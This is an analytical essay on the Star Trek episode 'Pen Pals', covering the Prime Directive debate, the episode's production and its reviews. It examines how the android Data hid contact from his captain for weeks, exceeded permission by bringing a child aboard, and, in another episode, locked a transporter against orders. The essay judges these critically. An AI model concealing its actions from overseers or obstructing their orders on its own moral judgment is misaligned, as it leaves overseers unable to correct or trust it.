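# "Pen Pals" (Star Trek: The Next Generation, 1989): Data's moral judgment and the Prime Directive

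## The episode, its android and its rule

"Pen Pals" is the fifteenth episode of the second season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science fiction television series that ran from 1987 to 1994. It first aired on 1 May 1989. In the episode, Data, an android officer on a starship, answers a radio call from a child whose planet is breaking apart. His service has a rule against contact with people like hers. The other officers have to decide whether to save her world, and then what to do about her having met them.

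The series takes place in the 24th century aboard the *Enterprise*, a ship of Starfleet, which is the exploratory and military service of an interstellar union called the Federation. Seven officers take part in the argument over the planet:

- Jean-Luc Picard, the captain, who has the last word.
- William Riker, the first officer and Picard's second in command.
- Data, the second officer, who runs ship's operations from the bridge.
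- Worf, the head of security, a Klingon (the Klingons are a warrior people) whom human parents raised.
- Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer and Data's closest friend.
- Deanna Troi, the ship's counselor, who can sense other people's emotions.
- Katherine Pulaski, the chief medical officer, new to the ship that season. When she came aboard, according to TV Tropes' *Star Trek* recap of the episode, she did not consider Data a sentient being at all.

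Wesley Crusher, a teenage acting ensign, has no part in the argument, but he leads the survey that makes a rescue possible.

### Data in early 1989

Data is a machine in human form. He went through Starfleet Academy like any other cadet and holds the rank of lieutenant commander. He says he has no emotions, but he is curious about them and would like to be more human.

Data's legal position had been in doubt until shortly before "Pen Pals". In "The Measure of a Man", which aired on 13 February 1989, a Starfleet scientist named Bruce Maddox gets an order transferring Data to his command so that he can take him apart and learn to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign. Maddox replies that Data is Starfleet's property and cannot resign, and the dispute goes to a hearing, where Picard argues for Data and Riker reluctantly argues against him. The judge rules that Data is not property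 and has the right to choose. The episode was Melinda Snodgrass's first script for the series, as Keith DeCandido (2011) notes in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch: "The Measure of a Man"*, and she later wrote "Pen Pals".

In that ruling, the judge expressly leaves open what Data is inside and gives him the freedom to find out for himself. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that he is sentient, although DeCandido (2011), on reaching "Pen Pals" in the same *Star Trek* rewatch, joked that Data had proved his sentience a few weeks earlier and now turned out to be sentimental too. The hearing also concerns only Data's choice about his own body. It doesn't address whether he can judge right and wrong when someone else's life is at stake, and answer for that judgment.

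### The Prime Directive

Characters in *Star Trek* often invoke the Prime Directive but rarely say what is in it. Women at Warp's *Ethics of the Prime Directive*, a podcast discussion with the philosopher Janet Stemwedel, identifies a line from "Bread and Circuses", a 1968 episode of the original series, as the closest thing to a definition on screen. In that episode, the officers of an earlier *Enterprise* look for the crew of a lost ship on a planet with slaves and televised gladiator fights. The rule forbids them to identify themselves or their mission, interfere with the planet's social development, or mention space, other worlds or more advanced civilizations. Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch of the episode (2016) explains that the rule applies there in full because the lost ship was the first from the Federation to reach the region.

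Those terms cover pre-warp civilizations, which are societies without faster-than-light travel. A looser form of the rule keeps Starfleet out of the internal politics of societies that do have it. Ordinary Federation citizens are exempt, according to *Prime Directive*, an article in the fan-edited encyclopedia Memory Alpha. In practice captains have wide discretion, though they have to justify any departure from the rule in the ship's log. Penalties run from a reprimand to a court-martial, but many well-known violators never face any. This seems inconsistent with the oath that the original captain, James Kirk, describes in another 1968 episode, which says a captain would sacrifice his life and even his crew before breaking the rule.

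The Prime Directive first came up in the original series' first season, in "The Return of the Archons", and Kirk got around it in the same scene by arguing that it protected only living, growing cultures. Histories of the show generally credit the idea to the producer Gene L. Coon. Stemwedel notes that "Bread and Circuses" dates from 1968, when the United States was deep in the Vietnam War and viewers may have been losing confidence that superior force in another country does no harm as long as it wins. This point about the audience doesn't establish what the writers had in mind.

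She also finds two moral intuitions in the rule. The first is that people bear some responsibility for the bad consequences of their actions, even unintended ones. The second is that a society ought to be able to choose its own course. Picard relies on the first in "Symbiosis", a first-season episode, when he calls the rule a philosophy and says that interference with less developed civilizations has always ended in disaster.

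Nothing in the 1968 wording deals with natural catastrophe. The novelist Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's review, blames "Pen Pals" for introducing the idea that Starfleet should let a civilization die out rather than contact it. "The Paradise Syndrome", also from 1968, supports at least his account of the history, because in that episode the *Enterprise* travels to a planet to stop an asteroid from hitting its pre-industrial inhabitants, and nobody brings up the Prime Directive.

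A written text of the rule appeared on screen much later, in "First Con-tact", an episode of the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy*. The episode streamed on 13 January 2022, according to TrekNews's preview, *Star Trek: Prodigy Episode 7* (2022), and StarTrek.com's *Recap* (2022) followed a day later. Some accounts wrongly date it to 2021, the year the series began. The text comes from a reference book, *Star Trek: Federation – The First 150 Years*. The first section of the text keeps the three prohibitions of 1968 almost word for word, adds cultural and technological development to social development, and makes an exception for societies that already know about the things Starfleet must hide.

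That section has no exception for a society that calls for help. Memory Alpha lists a general distress call as a possible ground for exemption, but it cites only "Pen Pals" itself and "Miri" (1966), and nobody in "Miri" mentions the Prime Directive. The best authority for the exception is therefore Picard's decision in this story, so he cannot be relying on settled law when he makes it.

### The plot

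The *Enterprise* is exploring a region where planet after planet has broken up. Riker puts Wesley in charge of the geological survey, his first command. Data is improving the ship's sensors as a project of his own. He picks up a weak radio signal from a girl asking whether anybody is out there, and he answers yes.

Wesley wants a slow, laborious scan, but Davies, an older member of his team, talks him out of it. Riker tells Wesley that authority came with the job and that he should trust his own judgment. Wesley orders the scan, and Davies runs it without complaint. The scan shows that dilithium, a crystal that starship engines need, has formed a lattice in the planet's crust. A piezoelectric effect (a coupling of electric charge and mechanical stress) is tearing the planet apart.

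Meanwhile, Data has been talking with the girl, Sarjenka, for eight weeks without revealing who he is. Her planet, Drema IV, is failing too. Data tells Picard, who calls the senior officers to his quarters. After they argue, Picard orders Data to cut the link. As Data isolates the signal, they hear Sarjenka pleading. Picard decides that she has asked for help and takes the ship to Drema IV.

Wesley's team devises a repair using probes that act as resonators and shatter the lattice. Picard lets Data warn Sarjenka, but no message gets through, and Data persuades him to allow a visit to the surface. Riker works the transporter himself. Data finds Sarjenka alone amid earthquakes and brings her aboard, to Picard's annoyance. She stays beside Data on the bridge while the crew fires the probes, which stabilize the planet.

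On Picard's orders, Pulaski erases Sarjenka's memory of Data and the ship. Data takes the sleeping girl home and leaves in her hand a stone from sickbay that sings when touched. Later he apologizes to Picard, who is grateful for the reminder that some obligations go beyond duty.

### Where the summaries disagree

Published accounts differ on a few points that matter for judging Data. In Memory Alpha's article on the episode, Picard orders Data to end contact as soon as Data reports it, and again after the officers' argument. DeCandido mentions only the later order, so that one, which both accounts include, is safer to rely on. StarTrek.com's official synopsis, which TrekCore's *Pen Pals* page reproduces, can be read to mean that Data learns of the danger to Drema IV only when he goes to Picard. In Memory Alpha's article, he goes to Picard because he has already worked out that the planet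 is in danger. The official synopsis also omits the erasure of Sarjenka's memory and mentions only her return home.

### How the episode was made

Hannah Louise Shearer pitched the story, and Maurice Hurley, who ran the writing staff that season, liked it immediately. In an interview reproduced by Memory Alpha, he called it his second favorite premise of the series and said it reminded him of sending out CQs (the amateur radio operator's call to anyone listening) from his bedroom when he was ten. Unlike the caller in the story, he never got a reply. He thought the finished episode "lost its purity, although it worked okay."

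Snodgrass wrote the teleplay. The staff considered several characters as the one who answers the child, and she persuaded them to choose Data. The revised final draft is dated 10 February 1989, three days before "The Measure of a Man" aired, so she had nearly finished the story of Data breaking the rule before any viewer had seen the hearing over his right to choose. The episode includes a scene of Picard riding in a simulation because Snodgrass was fond of horses. The crew shot it at a ranch near Los Angeles, the season's only location work. The orange make-up on Nikki Cox, the child who played Sarjenka, smudged so easily that the writers had to limit how close she and Data could get.

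The sharpest complaint came from the director, Winrich Kolbe, who recalled the first draft as a very personal story. He wasn't sure whether the producer, Rick Berman, or the series' creator, Gene Roddenberry, had asked for more technical material, but he said that "tech talk" then replaced the character scenes. His account fits the proportions of the episode. According to TV Tropes, Data's story takes over from Wesley's almost exactly halfway through, at the meeting in Picard's quarters.

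Kolbe also thought the premise needed to be developed further. He said that because Data is a machine, the question was "how far can he go before he becomes a threat" to himself, the girl or somebody else. The finished episode hardly explores this. Data's attachment to Sarjenka causes Picard a good deal of trouble but never makes Data dangerous to her.

### Reception

Critics disagree widely about "Pen Pals". DeCandido gave it 9 out of 10. He called the script first-rate and thought the scene in Picard's quarters was quite possibly the best discussion of the Prime Directive in any *Star Trek* episode. Zack Handlen, reviewing it for The A.V. Club in 2010, gave it a B−. Darren Mooney, on The M0vie Blog, found it "pretty mediocre" and thought it fell far short of its potential.

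Mooney likes the premise as much as DeCandido does. He sees a powerful conflict in an officer as innocent and idealistic as Data setting aside a basic regulation, but he objects that the story resolves it too easily. The crew repairs the planet without much difficulty, the memory erasure takes care of the rest, and nobody has to live with the consequences of breaking the rule. He also regards Wesley's half of the episode as padding. That is a bit harsh, since the scan Wesley orders uncovers the dilithium, but he is right that Davies gives in as soon as Wesley insists. DeCandido rates the episode highly largely because of the debate and the performances, while Mooney's low opinion is largely due to what follows the debate. Hurley and Kolbe, who made the episode, are closer to Mooney's view.

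## What Data decides, step by step

Data breaks the Prime Directive and says nothing about it for eight weeks. He then reports himself to Picard, and after that he usually asks before he acts. The main exception is bringing Sarjenka aboard. Darren Mooney's review on The M0vie Blog describes "Pen Pals" as a story about Data "disobeying direct orders". Mooney may be counting the Prime Directive as an order, which in a sense it is, but it is a general rule for everyone in Starfleet, and Data never refuses a captain who has just told him to stop.

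### The first answer

Data picks up a clearly artificial signal, which Great Books Guy (2024) describes as a pattern that has to be deciphered into words. The message is "Is anybody out there?", and Data replies "Yes."

Sarjenka doesn't mention any danger and asks only for an answer. Some accounts get this wrong. WhatCulture's *Star Trek* list of Picard's best speeches says that she begs Data to rescue her and that he violates the Prime Directive as a result, which puts the plea about eight weeks too early. Mooney describes him responding to a voice crying for help over subspace, the faster-than-light channel that starships use, but the signal was ordinary radio. Both versions make Data's first act look more urgent than it was. If she had been begging for her life, he would have had a strong reason to answer at once. Since she wasn't, he could have asked Picard first, and as far as he knew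 the delay would have harmed nobody.

Data may not have known that the Prime Directive applied when he replied. He knew that somebody on the planet had radio, and the weak signals strongly suggested but didn't prove that the Dremans were a pre-warp civilization. Michelle Erica Green, who reviewed the episode for TrekToday in 2008, thinks it was unlike Data not to tell Picard, and she suspects he knew from the start that he was doing something slightly improper. In any case, captains have some discretion over the Prime Directive, but Data was not the captain and had nobody's permission to reply.

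### Eight weeks of silence

Data soon worked out what kind of society Sarjenka lived in, and he kept talking to her. He was careful about what he said, so she learned his name but not that he was an android on a starship. This care is good evidence that he had the Prime Directive in mind, because the 1968 wording forbids officers to identify themselves or to mention space and other worlds. It doesn't separately ban conversation, so Data could argue that he had obeyed it. He doesn't, and the argument would be weak, because the prohibitions are meant to keep societies like hers unaware of Starfleet, and a continuing friendship with a Starfleet officer puts that at risk.

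Data's silence toward Picard is harder to excuse. The Prime Directive gave him a reason to hide the truth from Sarjenka, but not to keep his contact with her from his captain. No published account describes him lying about it, and apparently nobody asked. Still, he was the ship's second officer, and he had started something that only the captain could authorize.

The delay may also have had practical consequences. According to Great Books Guy, the fifth planet in Sarjenka's system had shattered within the previous 150 years, and all the others were suffering huge tectonic shifts. Data therefore had reason to worry about Sarjenka, who lived on the fourth planet, well before the eighth week. If he had spoken up in the first week, Picard could have ended the contact before it became a friendship, or, if he had decided to help, given the survey team more time to find a repair.

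### Telling Picard

When Data is sure that Drema IV will be destroyed like its neighbors, he goes to the holodeck, a room that simulates other places, and finds Picard with his horse. He compliments the horse and asks Picard for advice. Green thinks Data acts more out of concern for Sarjenka and her people than out of worry about the regulation. That seems right, since the regulation had been a problem for weeks and only the danger has changed.

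Data first gives up control of what happens next when he tells Picard about his contact with Sarjenka. He must expect that Picard may end it. He could have kept talking to her in secret or tried to help her by himself.

Only some accounts say that Picard ordered Data to end the contact while they were still on the holodeck. If he did, a detail in Keith DeCandido's *Star Trek* review suggests that Data obeyed. When the officers hear Sarjenka at their later meeting, she is pleading with Data to talk to her again, and DeCandido singles out her line "Data, where are you?" She would have no reason to ask this if Data were still answering her, so he had apparently stopped replying by then.

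### The order and the voice

Picard's order at the end of the meeting is the clearest test of Data's obedience. Data has said little during the argument. According to Green, he asks, "We are going to allow her to die, are we not?" and is preparing to cut the link when Picard raises a hand to stop him.

The accounts differ on how the officers come to hear Sarjenka. In Memory Alpha's summary, Data "plays" a transmission from her, which sounds deliberate, though the verb may mean only that he was at the controls. In DeCandido's, they hear her when Data isolates the frequency as a step in carrying out the order. DeCandido's version fits better with Green's, in which Data is already preparing to sever the connection. Data does not refuse the order in any of these accounts.

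The simpler explanation is that Sarjenka's voice came through because Data was following Picard's order. He may still have wanted the others to hear her. His question to Picard shows that he understood what the order meant for her, and an officer with his skills could presumably have closed the channel quietly. But even if he let her voice through on purpose, he was making a last appeal to a captain who could have ignored it, which would be a little manipulative but not defiant.

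### Going down and bringing her aboard

When no warning reaches Sarjenka by radio, Data asks to go in person. DeCandido says Data gets a yes by rationalizing, "just like a puppy". The captain lets him visit, although appearing in front of Sarjenka is a much larger breach of the Prime Directive than talking to her by radio.

Even with Picard's permission, Riker behaves as if the trip were illicit. He takes over the transporter and tells Miles O'Brien, the transporter chief, that he isn't involved and should take a nap. Data isn't disobeying Picard, but Starfleet might still object later. Riker seems to be keeping O'Brien out of trouble in case somebody asks.

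On the planet, Data finds the house empty. According to Memory Alpha, Sarjenka's family has already left, and she has come back for the transmitter she used to talk to him. Data had permission to warn her and direct her to a safe region, but instead he has O'Brien beam them both up. The official synopsis on TrekCore says that the planet was tearing itself apart faster than expected, which is a good reason for getting her out. Data exceeded his permission, but none of the accounts mentions an order from Picard against bringing her aboard, or a call to Picard first.

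Data next takes Sarjenka to the bridge, which is harder to defend. The earthquakes justify rescuing her, but not showing a child from a pre-warp civilization the command center of a starship. Sickbay would have kept her just as safe and shown her far less of the ship. Picard tries to have Troi take her there, but Sarjenka refuses to leave Data, and Picard gives way. Data then has to tell her politely that he needs his hands for his work.

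Green sees a slippery slope in Data's decisions. After speaking to Sarjenka, Data wants to meet her, then to keep her safe, then to take her aboard and explain that he is an android. He also suggests that she might someday travel among the stars. Each step goes only a little further than the last, and by the end he has told her nearly everything he hid for eight weeks.

### Three explanations

Melinda Snodgrass, who wrote the teleplay, gave two explanations of why Data answers. One, from an interview that Memory Alpha reproduces, is that he is an android, and "if you ask him a question, you're going to get an ..." This fits his first reply well, since "Yes" is a literal and complete answer to what Sarjenka asked, but it doesn't explain the next eight weeks of contact. It also can't mean that Data is compelled to answer, because he leaves the question "Data, where are you?" unanswered.

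Her other explanation is that Data is growing up. She called the episode his "age of innocence" story and said that he could step outside his careful Starfleet training and make a mistake, though she didn't mean that word as an insult. She considered him "more of a child than Wesley," and the episode supports the comparison. When Wesley gets his command, Picard tells him to admit ignorance and ask a question instead of blundering ahead. Wesley goes to Riker for help early on, but Data blunders ahead for eight weeks before he asks.

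Taken too far, this reading would excuse Data, because we don't usually blame children as we blame adults. But he is a lieutenant commander with years of service, and in "The Measure of a Man" a judge had just recognized his right to make a serious choice for himself. It would be odd to treat him as an adult when he refuses to let Maddox take him apart but as a child when he breaks a regulation.

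Mooney prefers empathy as the explanation. He argues that Data can't ignore the "loneliness inherent in that whisper from the darkness", and he thinks Snodgrass sees Data as more emotionally aware than Data realizes. He cites her commentary on "The Measure of a Man", where she recalled that her first draft met resistance for making Data too astute. Empathy fits the later part of the story, when Data has Sarjenka's reasons to act on. It fits his first reply less well, partly because Mooney treats the call Data is answering as a plea for help. The phrase about loneliness isn't good evidence of Data's own feelings, since Green connects the same words with Picard's understanding of the call.

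The explanations are most convincing when each is applied to a different part of the story. Data answers because somebody asked, and keeps answering because he is curious and the conversation is new to him. By the time he learns that Sarjenka may die, she is his friend, and her fate has become a reason for him to act. This change in his motives is roughly what growing up would look like for Data.

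Data can break a regulation without having emotions. An agent may break a rule because two things it cares about conflict, or because it has misjudged how much the rule matters, and neither requires an emotion. Feelings such as fear of punishment can also make people follow rules, so lacking emotions doesn't necessarily make an officer more obedient. Green likes the episode's suggestion that compassion and friendship come from reason as much as from emotion. On that view, Data needs only to understand that Sarjenka is alone and frightened, and to count that as a reason to act.

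Green also wonders whether Data is following some version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Even if we stretch the law to cover Dremans, Data's behavior doesn't fit it. He prepares to cut off contact with a child he expects to die, until Picard stops him. A robot bound by the first law could not do this, because in Asimov's scheme that law outranks obedience to orders.

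### Disobedience, and what it looks like when Data means it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes civil disobedience as a public and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who practice it are normally willing to accept the legal consequences. Conscientious refusal means declining to obey a more or less direct order, and it need not aim at wider change.

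Data's radio contact isn't civil disobedience, because he keeps it secret and never tries to change the Prime Directive. He comes closer to accepting the consequences, as civil disobedience requires, since he reports himself and later apologizes. It isn't conscientious refusal either, because he refuses no order. It is closer to what Rawls calls conscientious evasion, in which someone secretly breaks a law on grounds of conscience, as some people did with fugitive slave laws. But those people hid what they were doing because somebody's freedom depended on it. Nothing comparable depended on Data's silence in the early weeks, and it's doubtful that he was acting on conscience at that point.

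Bringing Sarjenka aboard can more plausibly be called an act of conscience, because Data does it for her sake and doesn't hide it. Even so, he is an officer at the scene making an emergency decision, and he doesn't present it as a protest.

In "The Quality of Life", a 1992 episode that Mooney mentions in passing, Data openly refuses an order. He comes to believe that the exocomps, small repair robots, are alive. When Picard and La Forge are trapped on a failing space station, Riker agrees to a plan that would save them but destroy the exocomps. Data locks the transporter to block the plan. Riker orders him to release it, and Data refuses, knowing that his captain and his best friend may die as a result. The officers resolve the deadlock by giving the choice to the exocomps, who find a way to rescue both men, though one exocomp is lost.

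A conscientious objector usually just declines to take part, but here Data also stops everyone else. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to object and decline to help, like a conscientious objector, but not to resist its overseers by deception or sabotage. By that standard, Data's question to Picard before he cuts the link is legitimate dissent. His eight weeks of silence would be a problem, because the model is also supposed to be open with the people it answers to. Locking the transporter would be a worse one, even though Data does it openly and for a moral reason.

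The director, Winrich Kolbe, had wanted "Pen Pals" to explore how far Data could go before he became a threat. "The Quality of Life" also comes closest to doing this, because Data's own moral judgment about the exocomps puts people in danger. In "Brothers" (1990) he seizes control of the *Enterprise*, but only because his creator has summoned him with a hidden signal. "Pen Pals" only hints at this kind of danger. Data never threatens Sarjenka, and their friendship leads to her rescue, but it is also part of the reason she needs rescuing, because she goes back to an empty house during an earthquake to fetch the transmitter that connects her to him.

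### What kind of agent this makes him

The philosopher James Moor's *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) distinguishes several kinds of ethical agent. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount, behaves well because its designers built it to avoid bad outcomes. An explicit ethical agent can represent ethical considerations and reason from them to a decision. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments, and has the consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about things) and free will that we normally attribute to adult humans.

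Data is clearly more than an implicit agent, because no safeguard could have settled his problem in advance: obeying the Prime Directive meant letting Sarjenka die. He qualifies as an explicit agent because he recognizes the conflict, takes it to someone with the authority to resolve it, and later argues for a particular exception. Whether he is a full agent depends partly on whether he is conscious, a question that the judge in "The Measure of a Man" left open and "Pen Pals" doesn't settle. His justifications are also rather thin, and he lets the other officers make most of the case for saving Drema IV.

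Later episodes complicate this by giving Data ethical subroutines. In the second part of "Descent" (1993), Data's android brother, Lore, has shut down Data's ethical program, and Data experiments on La Forge until his crewmates restore it. Victor Grech, Mariella Scerri and David Zammit, in *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (2020), treat such programs as a machine's version of conscience and compare them with Asimov's laws. If Data's decency depends on a program someone else can switch off, one might conclude that he was only ever an implicit agent.

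"Descent" shows that Data needs his ethical program to behave morally, but not that the program makes his decisions for him. Humans also need working brains to behave well, and a brain injury can change a person's character without proving that the earlier character was fake. Evidence that the program produces a fixed response to each kind of case would count against Data, but in "Pen Pals" he responds to the same child in different ways as he learns more and as his orders change.

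A moral agent must also be able to answer for its decisions, and this is easy for Data in the episode. He apologizes to Picard, so he evidently thinks he caused the trouble, but by then the planet is safe and the captain is grateful. He would have had much more to answer for if the repair had failed or if Sarjenka had died fetching the transmitter.

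## The argument over saving the planet

When the officers gather in Picard's quarters, they argue about whether they may try to save Drema IV, though none of them knows yet whether the *Enterprise* can. In the dialogue that IMDb reproduces, Picard summons Riker while Riker is still telling Wesley to trust his own judgment, so Wesley hasn't yet ordered the scan that explains why the planets break up.

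DeCandido's *Star Trek* review describes how the director placed the actors. Worf stands rigid with his arms folded. La Forge and Pulaski keep getting up and sitting down, while Riker and Troi sit calmly. Picard is behind his desk, and Data is off to the side, unusually quiet.

### Worf's absolute rule

Worf thinks there is nothing to discuss because the Prime Directive is an absolute, not a matter of degrees. Pulaski replies that this kind of rigidity seems "callous, and even a little cowardly."

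Pulaski criticizes Worf's attitude, but Worf's argument is also incomplete. Even an absolute rule forbids only what it covers, and a repair that no Dreman notices would reveal nothing about Starfleet or other worlds. It would affect the Dremans' development only by allowing it to continue. According to Memory Alpha, the Prime Directive eventually had 47 sub-orders and guidance on what counts as interference, so an officer who calls it absolute still has to interpret it.

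WhatCulture's *10 Dumbest Things In Star Trek* similarly objects that the ship could have saved the planet without communicating with anyone on it. This is easier to see in hindsight. Nobody at the meeting had a repair to propose, but there might have been one they could make secretly, and that was a good reason to look before giving up.

Picard had already rejected Worf's view of rules in general. In the first-season episode "Justice" (1987), he says that there can be no justice while laws are absolute, a line Screen Rant lists among his best. A planet's authorities have condemned Wesley to death for damaging some plants, and Picard takes him home in spite of the Prime Directive. Because he made an exception for one member of his own crew, it is harder to see why he couldn't make one for millions of strangers.

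### The cosmic plan

Picard urges caution because what the crew does now may profoundly affect the future. He begins to say what would follow if they could see every possible outcome, and Riker finishes that they would be gods, which they are not. Riker adds that if there is a cosmic plan, interfering would be the height of hubris. La Forge asks whether he means that the Dremans are fated to die. Riker thinks they should consider it, and La Forge answers, "Consider it considered and rejected!"

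Troi replies that if there is a plan, the crew may be part of it, and their presence at that moment may be too. Memory Alpha's plot summary describes her as siding with Riker, but the lines quoted further down the same page show her countering him. Her reply shows that a cosmic plan can't guide the crew, because whatever they decide would be part of it. It doesn't establish that they should save the Dremans, since a plan could just as well include a starship that flies past.

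Riker's argument would also rule out medicine. On Women at Warp, Janet Stemwedel asks how many people would have died if we had let nature take its course with the coronavirus. She also finds it odd to call other people's world "nature" rather than a civilization. Picard never adopts Riker's argument, and he bases his order to cut the link on the Prime Directive. WhatCulture nonetheless blames Riker's cosmic plan for the crew's decision to do nothing.

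The point about uncertainty is better than the point about fate, and it doesn't depend on a plan. If the Dremans survive, they might conquer their neighbors or do a great deal of good, and the officers can't rule out either. They do know that everyone on Drema IV will die if nothing changes. Kirk reasons this way in "For the World Is Hollow and I Have Touched the Sky", a 1968 episode quoted by WhatCulture, about a people who don't know that their world is a spaceship on a collision course. He says that learning the truth may change them, but that this is better than exterminating them.

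### Where the exceptions would stop

Picard makes the most serious argument in the scene. He asks whether the officers would make the same exception for an epidemic, then for a war, and then for an oppressive government. If the number of deaths justifies saving the Dremans, it seems to justify interference whatever the cause of death. But the Prime Directive is meant to stop officers from taking sides in other societies' wars or replacing their governments. An officer who would save the Dremans therefore needs a reason not to intervene in those cases.

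There is a reason to treat stopping a geological disaster differently from stopping a war or removing a government. Shattering a crystal lattice in a planet's crust doesn't take sides in a dispute or overrule any decision the Dremans have made. Stopping a war usually requires defeating one of the parties, and removing a government requires deciding who governs next. An epidemic is closer to an earthquake, but treating it would normally mean meeting the patients and changing their medicine. The boundary is unclear in such intermediate cases, though Drema IV is clearly a geological disaster.

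This answer doesn't mean that Starfleet should always stay out of politics. Reasons to Believe's *Star Trek's Prime Directive and Moral Relativism* objects that people who follow the rule lose the right to judge or condemn what another culture does. Stemwedel also doubts that respecting a culture requires outsiders to accept its oppression of its own members, and she thinks outsiders may be obliged to help them. Both objections concern the political cases at the end of Picard's list. The earthquakes are different because someone can want them to stop without judging Dreman society.

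Picard then says that the rule also protects the officers, "to prevent us from allowing our emotions to overwhelm our judgment," in IMDb's wording. Pulaski answers that her emotions are involved, because Data's friend is going to die and that means something. In TV Tropes' *Star Trek* recap, Worf growls that it means something to Data, and Pulaski snaps that this doesn't invalidate the emotion.

Picard has a point about emotions in general. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save one sick girl they have heard about but care much less about deaths that appear only as statistics. A captain who felt strongly about one child might well sacrifice others to save her. That conflict doesn't arise here, because saving Sarjenka's planet saves everyone else on it. The thought of her death upsets the officers more than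 the deaths of millions of people they have never heard from, but acting on that feeling would save them all.

Riker calls the whole discussion a "perfectly vicious little circle." Each proposal has met an objection by then, and nobody has changed anyone's mind.

### From sophistry to a plea

La Forge, Data and Pulaski are all keen to treat Sarjenka's messages as a call for help, which would give them a way around the Prime Directive. Picard calls this sophistry, a clever but unsound argument. He has some reason to, since her first message asked only whether anybody was out there, and the officers are plainly looking for a loophole.

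Picard then orders Data to cut the link, and they hear Sarjenka's voice. He tells Data, "Your whisper from the dark has now become a plea," and says that they cannot turn their backs. According to DeCandido, Picard records her message in the ship's log as a distress call. He therefore relies on the argument he has just dismissed.

Sarjenka's line "Data, where are you?" fits DeCandido's account, in which she only wants Data to talk to her again, better than Memory Alpha's, in which she asks him to help her planet. If DeCandido is right, she hasn't asked anyone to save her planet. She couldn't have asked for a starship's help anyway, because Data had hidden from her that he was on one.

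The officers learn almost nothing new from hearing Sarjenka's voice, since they already knew that she was a child, that Data was her friend and that she was going to die. But she is now addressing them, and they would have to ignore her if they did nothing. Stemwedel thinks that once two peoples have made contact, they belong to the same moral community, and each has to listen when the other asks for something and explain itself if it can't help. On this view Sarjenka's plea matters, and Data in particular owes his frightened friend an answer. But an answer is much less than the repair of a planet, so the plea can't be the main reason for the repair.

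It would also be odd for the Dremans' lives to depend on whether anyone heard Sarjenka's call. Had Data obeyed the Prime Directive from the start, nobody on the ship would have been listening, and on Picard's reasoning the *Enterprise* would have been free to let her people die. The exception was available only because an officer had already broken the rule. Most likely, her voice made the officers feel what they already knew, and treating her call as a distress call gave Picard a reason to act that he could defend in his log. DeCandido comes close to saying this when he writes that the crew try hard to justify helping because the alternative is too awful to contemplate. By Picard's own account, the rule exists to guard against moments like this. He still makes the right decision, but his stated reason is weaker than Pulaski's.

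### Whether a child can consent for a planet

Jarrah, one of the hosts of Women at Warp, likes the exception for requests. She argues that outsiders can exploit people or do damage by misunderstanding them, and that responding to a request respects their agency and their knowledge of their own situation. This is a good reason to prefer invited help to uninvited help, but it is weaker in Sarjenka's case because she is one small girl and speaks for nobody else.

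Stemwedel notes that Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most closely associated with respect for autonomy, didn't treat children as fully autonomous. We generally don't let a child consent to her own surgery, so Sarjenka can hardly consent to Starfleet altering her planet's crust. She also doesn't know about the plan. Real consent would require a Dreman with authority to understand who was offering help and what it involved, but the Prime Directive forbids Starfleet from telling the Dremans any of this.

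But a child can report a fire. Firefighters treat her call as information that people are in danger, not as permission from everyone in the building, and they put the fire out because the residents presumably don't want to burn. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. Sarjenka's call can serve the same purpose. The officers could presume that the Dremans wanted to live, and they could have presumed it before she called.

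### For and against noninterference

The first argument for the Prime Directive is that well-meant interference can do harm. The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2021), in *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, considers the rule an intentional criticism of American foreign policy during the Vietnam War and calls it bold for mainstream television. He cites "Patterns of Force" (1968), in which a Federation historian tries to bring order to a struggling planet by copying the organization of Nazi Germany, but ends up with a regime that persecutes its neighbors.

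Stemwedel traces the Prime Directive to responsibility for unintended harm and respect for autonomy, and compares it to the Hippocratic Oath. She says early Greek physicians were serious about not operating unless they had good reason to think the patient would end up better off. She suggests that Starfleet similarly ask whether it has a way to intervene that will probably work and won't cause something comparably bad. The officers could pass this test only after their meeting, once Wesley's team had designed the probes.

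*Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?* reports her conclusion, from an article for *Forbes*, that the Prime Directive is valuable as long as Starfleet allows exceptions. Decker points out that exceptions need criteria, and that the rule supplies none because it tells captains only what they may not do. He considers a double standard, in which junior officers would treat the rule as absolute, because following it usually produces the best results, while experienced captains would judge which action does the most good in a particular case. Starfleet seems to work roughly this way. Under this standard, Data's first reply would be wrong, and Picard would decide what to do about Drema IV. That is awkward here, because Picard would have had nothing to decide if Data had followed the rule.

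In his comments under DeCandido's review, Christopher L. Bennett makes the strongest objection to noninterference. He thinks the Prime Directive should protect other societies from Starfleet's habit of assuming that it knows best. In his view, contact does harm only when outsiders impose their choices. Cultures have always borrowed from one another, and medieval Europe flourished with the help of the compass, gunpowder and printing, all of which came from elsewhere. If Starfleet could save a people but lets them die without telling them, it has made the largest possible choice on their behalf.

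A commenter called Pendard replies that Bennett has misdescribed the options, and that Starfleet can either act without knowing the consequences or leave events alone. Pendard argues that if Starfleet acts, it is responsible for whatever follows, forever, and if it doesn't, only the people involved are responsible. Pendard adds that the Federation can't save every species and has no standing to choose among them. Pendard also doubts that new ideas are as harmless as Bennett suggests, given what happened to many aboriginal societies after Europeans arrived.

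Pendard is right that rescuers take on responsibility. If the probes had broken the planet apart sooner, the crew would have been to blame. But that doesn't mean bystanders have no responsibility. A later commenter objects that once you know about a disaster, not acting is also your choice, and that otherwise inaction would always be moral. Pendard's reply also applies better to wars than to earthquakes, because it makes some sense to hold a society responsible for a war it started, but the Dremans did not put dilithium in their planet. Limited resources are a good reason not to search the galaxy for endangered species, but a poor reason to leave when the ship is already in the area.

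Bennett's argument also raises a problem for the rescue, because the crew repairs the planet without consulting the Dremans. This preserves their ability to make choices but gives them no say in the rescue itself. If choice mattered most, Picard should have contacted a Dreman government. But he had little time for that with the planet coming apart, and the Dremans who survive can at least make their own decisions afterward.

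### Kant, Confucius and Aristotle

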